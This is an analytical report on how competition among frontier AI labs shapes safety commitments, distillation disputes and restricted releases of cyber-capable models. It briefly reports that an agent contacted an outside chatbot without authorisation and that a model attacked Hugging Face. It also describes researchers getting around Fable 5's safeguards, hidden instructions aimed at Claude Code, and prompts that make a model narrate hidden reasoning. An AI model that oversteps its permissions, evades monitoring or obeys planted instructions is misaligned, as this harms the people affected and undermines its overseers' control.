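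| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons | Google's adoption of the protections may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, or bring one significantly closer | A model may no longer count as unique if a rival's model already makes the scenario possible |
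| xAI, August 2025 | A model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted requests, or is dishonest at least half the time on a particular test | The limits are fixed numbers that don't depend on rivals |

Under a standard like Meta's, a rival's release can change the result of a model's risk assessment even if no one invokes an exception. If a competitor releases a model that can design a dangerous virus, the next model with the same ability may no longer be what makes the attack possible. OpenAI avoids this problem, at least when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, by comparing the model with tools from 2021.

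A fixed limit can still be lenient. xAI's limit on dishonesty would let it release a model that was dishonest in 49% of the test cases, however well its competitors' models did.

### How one careless company can lower the standard

In the earlier example, three careful companies block 90% of dangerous requests and a careless newcomer blocks 40%. If each careful company has a clause that lets it lower its blocking rate as long as it stays ten points above the least careful rival, all three can drop to 50%, even though none of them wanted to start a race to the bottom. If another company enters and blocks only 20%, they can drop to 30%.

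OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than a careless rival, which prevents its standard from falling below that rival's. But if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep this promise with few of its own.

Informal imitation could have a similar effect. Suppose the three companies have no such clause, but in each round each one moves to the average of its competitors' blocking rates, while the newcomer stays at 40%. Their rate falls from 90% to 73% after one round and to 47% after five, and it keeps approaching 40% even though three of the four companies started at 90%.

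The main reply to this argument is that OpenAI's clause also forbids any change that would meaningfully increase overall risk. If companies applied that condition honestly, most of the fall to 50% could happen only where criminals would have switched models anyway. But if several companies each made a change that looked too small to matter, the combined increase in risk could be large. A better test would be to consider what would happen if every company in the same position used the clause.

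### When a conditional promise rewards strictness

A promise to be strict only if others are strict can work better than an unconditional one. Suppose two companies can each be strict about safety or cut corners. Each earns 4 if both are strict and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 5 and the strict company earns 1.

If company A is strict no matter what, company B earns 5 by cutting corners and only 4 by being strict, so it cuts corners. If A instead promises to copy whatever B does, B earns 4 by being strict and 2 by cutting corners, so it has a reason to be strict. The promise works only if B believes it, A can see what B is doing, and A can respond before B builds a lasting lead.

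Anthropic's promise to match competitors if they all have strong safety measures rewards them for being careful, but one careless company can release Anthropic from the promise. The other companies then lose part of their reward. If there are five relevant competitors and each has an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

Companies keep much of their safety and security work private, so OpenAI and Anthropic will often not know how careful their rivals are. In that case, OpenAI's normal requirements stay in force, because it must confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes them. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, however, doesn't bind it unless it has strong evidence that they are careful. In this respect, OpenAI's clause is the more cautious of the two, though critics attacked both.

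Some evidence suggests that companies also copy each other's improvements. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for which risks to track. But writing better reports costs much less than delaying a model, so this doesn't show that companies would match a rival's expensive precautions.

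### The defence of keeping up

Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a less careful one. OpenAI similarly says that its own pause hurt it competitively and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

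Whether a pause by one company reduces the total risk depends on how careless its rival is. In a hypothetical race where only the winner can cause a catastrophe, a careful company has a 60% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Its rival has a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing one if it wins. The total risk is 11%. If the careful company pauses to improve its safeguards, the risk from its own model falls to 1%, but its chance of winning falls to 30% and the rival's rises to 70%. The total risk then rises to 14.3%.

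If the rival's model carried a risk of only 8%, the same pause would reduce the total from 6.2% to 5.9%. The pause would increase the total only if the rival's risk were above 9%, nearly twice the careful company's original 5%. So a company's belief that it is somewhat more careful than its competitors isn't enough reason to skip the pause.

Companies are poor judges of whether a rival would handle the lead less safely than they would. OpenAI and Anthropic may each sincerely believe this about the other and could each use it to justify continuing development, though at most one of them can be right.

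The calculation assumes that the rival ignores the pause. In some of the formal race models, a credible slowdown by one company leads others to slow down too, which would make a pause more attractive. A joint commitment would avoid much of the problem, and Anthropic presents its recommendations for the industry as a step towards one. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in July that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The case for a joint commitment leaves open what a company should do before one exists.

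### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

The April 2025 framework mainly covered what OpenAI had to do before releasing a model, with stronger requirements during development only for the most dangerous models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, focuses much more on the period before release. The Hugging Face attack had shown that a model could do serious damage long before customers could use it.

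OpenAI's new rules divide a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to the public, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training the model or decide not to release it.

During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make them behave safely. It puts several layers of isolation around them and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. Once staff start using a model for everyday work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI then relies more on filters, monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

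OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but this won't help much if people take hours to give the order. In the September incident that led to its eleven-day pause, monitoring detected an agent's unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the work until two and a half hours after that.

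These requirements depend on how OpenAI is using the model, regardless of what its competitors do. That makes sense for accidents during training, where a rival's carelessness doesn't excuse OpenAI's own. But the rules are voluntary, and they don't remove the competitive pressure to save on costly monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, though the company attributed this to underestimating what the model could do rather than to saving money.

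## Protecting a lead: secrecy, copying and refusal to supply rivals

A company can more easily pay for long tests and constant monitoring when rivals can't quickly copy its product, so even one that cares a lot about safety has a commercial reason to guard its technology. It may also have a safety reason. Outsiders often struggle to tell which reason is behind a restriction, because hiding how a model works can hinder criminals, competitors and independent researchers alike.

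### What makes a lead last

The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that an inventor's profits depend on appropriability, which is how well the inventor can keep control of the knowledge behind the invention, and on control of complementary assets. These assets are the other things a company needs to turn the invention into something people will pay for, such as factories or a sales network. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, for example, still dominate the synthetic insulin market more than twenty years after the patents on the formula expired, because they kept their brands and distribution.

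In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply Teece's ideas to AI. They think patents protect AI models poorly, because much AI research is too abstract to patent and patent offices work slowly compared with the industry. Google researchers also described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. Secrecy works better, because a developer can withhold a model's parameters, its training data and the details of its training. Engineers also learn some of the necessary skills by trial and error, so a rival can't get them from a textbook.

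Still, Azoulay and colleagues don't expect secrecy to keep rivals out for long, because engineers change jobs and models leak. They expect complementary assets to matter more, such as computing power, the capacity to serve customers, private training data and user feedback. They predict that a few companies will dominate the market.

Safety procedures can also protect a company's lead. A company with experienced testers and a record of careful releases may win over customers and regulators that a newcomer can't, which gives it a selfish reason to spend more on safety.

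### The Google memo of 2023

In early April 2023, senior Google engineer Luke Sernau circulated an internal memo arguing that the company was losing its edge in AI to open-source developers, according to Fortune (2023). The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked text in May. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, confirmed that the memo was authentic, but stressed that it was one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it.

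Sernau was reacting to another leak, that of Meta's Llama. On March 3, someone had posted the model's parameters online, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. Within a month, universities and start-ups had built several new models on it. Sernau claimed that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

The leak had a lasting effect. Azoulay and colleagues found that by the end of 2023, 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But the $100 covered only adapting the model, since Meta had already paid to train it.

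Sernau was roughly right that open-weight models would stay close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match the scores of closed models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months and found that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one.

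The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?* argues that open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and probably by even more on real work.

Sernau's conclusion about moats has held up less well. Anthropic and OpenAI together earned $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three years after the memo. Anthropic's revenue also far exceeded its computing costs, which shouldn't happen if customers regard a free model as an equal substitute.

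That could still change. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open-weight model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. But they think the open-weight models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. So open models have been good enough to test Sernau's prediction for only a few months.

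A lead of a few months can be valuable. Suppose a new model costs *F* to develop and earns an extra *m* a month until an equally good free model appears *L* months later. Ignoring what it earns afterwards, it pays for itself if

*m* × *L* > *F*

If *F* is $3 billion and *m* is $1 billion, a four-month lead brings in $4 billion and leaves $1 billion for other things, including safety. If copying cuts the lead to two months, the company loses $1 billion.

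### Secret methods

Some secrets spread without a leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how researchers gossip, move to other companies, and work out methods from public information. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to help others reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several other labs followed within months, some with several times less computing power for training.

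But even a company that learned the method on release day would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader kept improving. Leaders also copy from the companies behind them, especially those that publish their work. Epoch AI therefore doubts that borrowed methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. This fits the view of Azoulay and colleagues that secrecy is the weaker part of a leader's protection.

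### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a model made by Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

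Companies also distil their own models, usually to make a cheaper version. The disputes are about distilling someone else's model without permission.

The copier learns most from the reasoning that leads to an answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with a small open-weight model that solved fewer than 1% of a set of school-level maths problems. Training it on questions and final answers raised its score to 3%. When the training data also included reasoning from a commercial model made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, it scored between 52% and 55%. On harder problems, reasoning raised the score only to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% from final answers alone. (The initial score is so low that the small model may have partly lacked the habit of writing out its steps, in which case the easy problems exaggerate how much mathematics it learned.)

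This gives developers a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning. Many now show only a summary, but in the experiment a copying model still learned something from summaries, though less than from the full reasoning.

### Contract terms and identity checks

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms similarly restrict customers from training competing systems without permission.

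The terms are meant to protect American companies from copying, but they can also push other American companies towards Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model. It could do this legally, while the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit the equivalent.

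Enforcing the terms is hard, particularly abroad. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance said that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

Providers can instead check who their customers are and close suspicious accounts. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Because a single account may look normal, Anthropic has to look for patterns across many accounts to find the copiers.

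As a further defence, three US security agencies have advised providers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* argues that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A provider that degrades its answers to suspected copiers could harm many honest customers by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of its million accounts belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of honest customers. The provider would degrade answers for 900 copiers and almost 10,000 honest customers. It could reduce the harm by investigating flagged accounts first, or by blocking them openly so their owners could appeal.

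### The accusations against Chinese companies

The agencies made this suggestion in an advisory on September 8, 2026, in which they accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, and objected to how these companies were using it. The Next Web summarises the accusations:

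| Company | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions |
| StepFun | Copying reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
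| Z.AI | Extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also say operators disguised their requests by sending them through cloud companies and resellers that removed identifying details. When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. Some asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can recover some of what the developer meant to hide.

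The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of saying that the government directed them.

China's government had already rejected similar accusations in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that the claims lacked evidence and were a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

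The ministry has a point about double standards. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) says that the American lab Zyphra also distils from other models, because this is much cheaper than paying people to write training data. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the difference between learning from a model that its developer has released for anyone to use and opening fake accounts to get around a ban.

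It is well established that Chinese developers distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that the practice was mainstream in industry. But those documents don't prove each of the agencies' claims, and one claim looks doubtful. According to Caixin Global, the agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days later. For part of that time, DW reported, the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 from foreign nationals. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used some Fable data late in training, but had little time to do so.

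### How much distillation narrows the gap

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

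Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power "several times" without closing it. If "several" means three, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power could perform as if it had three tenths.

Evidence on how closely smaller models can match the model they learn from is patchy. When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's own 97.3%. But on a harder test, the smallest scored only 28.9%, compared with R1's 79.8%. Models trained this way, known as distilled models, may also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work.

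The data needed to distil a model is easier to obtain than one might expect. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Lambert argues that distillation matters less than it used to. It is most useful early in fine-tuning, when a developer is teaching a model a new kind of task from good examples. Much of the later improvement comes from the model's own trial and error in reinforcement learning, which copied answers can't replace. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, so a copier may not need the newest version of Claude or GPT. Beren, of Zyphra, agrees that the big gains come later, though Zyphra itself distils and so benefits if people think the practice is fairly harmless.

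These accounts suggest that distillation is a substantial shortcut for companies with limited computing power, but does not fully explain their progress. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that completely cutting off access to distillation would set some of them back only temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies that have plenty of their own data.

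Distillation can also weaken safety. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's guardrails. This is plausible because a copier can collect the useful answers and leave out the refusals. A criminal could then get some of Claude's abilities without Anthropic's filters, and Anthropic's spending on those filters would protect fewer people.

However, the threat of distillation gives a company little reason to rush a release. A copier can't start collecting answers until the model is available, so another month of testing delays the copier by a month too. The delay helps only rivals developing similar abilities on their own. A company that worries mainly about copying has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer.

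### Cutting off Windsurf

A company can also refuse to supply a competitor. In June 2025, Anthropic did this to Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool let programmers choose among several companies' models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic had also competed with Windsurf since February, when it launched its own coding tool, Claude Code.

Windsurf said Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all its direct supply of the Claude 3 models. Its statement, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), says Windsurf was willing to pay for the capacity. Windsurf bought some capacity from other providers, stopped offering the models directly to free users and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an alternative. Programmers could still use Claude in Windsurf with their own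 Anthropic accounts.

The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf had also lacked direct access to Claude 4 when Anthropic launched it in May, while the rival tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. The shortage may well have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to cut Windsurf's access in particular.

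OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the company instead. By July 16, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

The episode did limited damage because Windsurf could offer Gemini and get some Claude capacity elsewhere. It would have been much worse for a company whose product depended on a single model. AI companies' customers therefore have a reason to avoid relying on one supplier, and perhaps to keep an open-weight model in reserve, since no supplier can withdraw a copy the customer already has.

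### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

Kaplan was open about Anthropic's commercial motive. When a company cites safety instead, outsiders can look at how the restriction works:

- **Does it track danger or rivalry?** A safety rule should apply to dangerous uses and users, whoever they are. A commercial rule applies to competitors, even when what they want to do is harmless.
- **Does it bind the company's own products?** If an ability is too dangerous for customers' software, the company should have a good explanation for offering it in its own.
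- **Does it end when the danger does?** A company acting for safety should be able to say what would make it lift the restriction, such as a better filter.

The ban on training competing models looks commercial by this test. It covers a harmless rival chatbot as well as a dangerous one, while OpenAI and Anthropic remain free to distil their own models. Stopping fraudulent accounts is harder to classify because it can prevent both copying and misuse.

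OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning is a harder case, because the company gave both safety and competitive reasons. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. The model therefore had to be free to write what it "thought", so OpenAI couldn't train it to make its reasoning polite or compliant with policy. The raw text might then contain things that OpenAI didn't want users to see. OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" as a factor in the decision. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train their models on the reasoning.

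The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the model to clean up its reasoning, but a weaker reason to hide that reasoning from everyone. Complaints from users who could read the raw text might pressure OpenAI to clean it up, but OpenAI could have shown it to vetted safety researchers without much of that pressure. OpenAI also hid the model's reasoning on ordinary maths and coding problems, which is rarely dangerous but very useful to anyone trying to copy the model.

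OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning text in its own product, ChatGPT, which counts in its favour. But Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reports that ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning, while developers using o1 through the API saw none of it, even though they paid for every reasoning token. Fear of copying explains this difference more easily than safety does, because the API is the easiest way to collect answers in bulk.

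OpenAI's announcement didn't say when it would lift the restriction. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its full reasoning visible. The following month, OpenAI began showing users more detailed summaries, though not the raw reasoning. OpenAI hadn't said the risks of showing the reasoning had gone away, so pressure from a more open rival seems the more likely explanation.

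## Limiting who may use the strongest models

A company that thinks some people could use a model's answers to do harm can sell the model only to customers it has vetted. OpenAI took an early step in this direction in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

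In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models that were good at breaking into computers. The US government then added restrictions of its own.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far. The company said it wouldn't release the model to the public yet because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

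Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. More than 40 others also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times the price of its Opus models. At those rates, a coding job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost $50. Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in credits, enough for two million such jobs, so the price probably mattered little to the partners at first.

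On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement and used it regularly afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

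### Filtering requests

On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which only Glasswing partners could use. The two differ in their safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for signs of hacking, risky biology or chemistry, or distillation. If they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

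Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict because it preferred an early release with crude filters to a later one with precise ones. The classifiers sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also cut the price to $10 and $50 per million tokens, so a job that had cost $50 now cost $20.

Anthropic had thus largely replaced limits on who could use its strongest models with limits on what customers could use them for. A bank could now use Fable 5 to write software, but its security team got the weaker model for test attacks unless Anthropic had vetted the team.

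### The government's order and its request

Anthropic had chosen the limits itself until June 12, three days after the launch, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order came in a letter at 5:21 that afternoon, without details of the security concern.

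The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but at least one outside expert, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, agreed with it. He reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

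The government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of American organisations on June 26, while Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

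On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol, to about 20 customers after receiving a request rather than an order. The government approved each customer individually, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. It opened the model to the public on July 9, after the government had approved a broad release (Quartz (2026)).

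OpenAI may have had no legal duty to agree, but the request must have been hard to refuse because the government had forced its main rival's best models offline two weeks earlier. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing who got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight."

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Who decided | Days since April 7 |
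|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations | Anthropic | 0 |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber goes to vetted defenders | OpenAI | 30 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 opens to the public, with filters | Anthropic | 63 |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline | Anthropic, to comply with a government order | 66 |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 returns for some American organisations | US government | 80 |
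| June 26 | GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the government's request | 80 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic, after the government lifted its order | 85 |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 opens to the public | OpenAI, with government approval | 93 |

### Was Mythos really dangerous?

Some people doubted Anthropic's reasons for holding Mythos back. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement seemed "overhyped" and objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

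Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, but they had used an early internal version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

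Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier AI tools. In general, though, Mythos seemed to raise fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers time.

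A large improvement in a model's ability to exploit flaws can be dangerous even if the model gets little better at finding them, because an attacker has to do both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model finds 50% of the flaws in a system and can exploit 4% of those, or 2% of all the flaws. A new model that finds 55% and can exploit 40% of those can exploit 22% of all the flaws, eleven times as many.

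Epoch AI's review mostly supports Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. There is less support for the idea that defenders needed Mythos in particular. They mainly have to find and fix flaws, and older models could already do much of the finding.

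### Other explanations

Anthropic also got a lot of publicity from describing its model as too dangerous to release. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had needlessly alarmed people, though he conceded there was some truth to it. The public release in June came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

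The publicity probably helped Anthropic, but it would have helped whether or not the danger was real, so it isn't much evidence either way. It was also expensive, since Anthropic kept its best product from nearly all its customers for two months.

A shortage of computing power is a more plausible explanation for the limits. Mythos Preview was expensive, and even in June Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had enough capacity. Anthropic probably couldn't have served Mythos to everyone in April even if it had wanted to. But a company that is short of chips can raise its price or make customers queue, so a shortage alone wouldn't require it to choose customers by whether they protect infrastructure such as a power grid.

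Scarcity also can't explain why the restriction continued. Anthropic still sells its latest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations, even though it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 and so presumably costs about the same to run.

Protection against copying is a weaker explanation for what happened in April. Limiting access to a few customers makes copying harder, but those customers included Google, which builds rival models. Concern about copying had more influence on the design of Fable 5. Besides adding the distillation filter, Anthropic limited the model's help with developing other frontier language models, for example with building systems to train them. Willison pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that users aren't told when this happens.

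Anthropic justified this hidden limit partly as a safety measure, because recent models can speed up their own development, and partly as a way to enforce its terms of service. The limit looks at least partly commercial, since it also affects engineers working on harmless rival models.

The evidence therefore fits mixed motives. Danger best explains why Anthropic vetted customers and still does. Scarce computing power may have lengthened the wait for access, and the company gained publicity from a decision it had other reasons to make.

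### How soon rivals caught up

On April 8, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would also release it only to a small set of companies. Altman announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on April 30, and OpenAI opened it to vetted defenders a week later. A person familiar with the model rated it roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

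That would be a lag of 30 days, which is probably too short because Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits in Epoch AI's review. OpenAI had a better claim to have caught up on June 26, when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, one of the harder exploitation tests, while producing a third as much output. This was 80 days after Anthropic's announcement.

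A Chinese developer, Z.AI, took longer. In October, Anthropic said that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, according to *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). This was about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and eight months after it first had models of that class, in February.

On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. By these measures, OpenAI had one less than a month later, and Z.AI had one after about four months. Two companies aren't "many", but the predicted timeline already looks too long.

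OpenAI also restricted its model, which Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) described as a response to Mythos. OpenAI already had an access programme it could add the model to, so it can't simply have copied Anthropic. It offered GPT-5.5 with strong safeguards for most defensive work and kept the Cyber version, which had looser safeguards, for the most thoroughly vetted users. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement a month later when it split its own model into Fable and Mythos, and neither company gave the public its strongest hacking tool without filters.

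### What a rival's release does to a restriction

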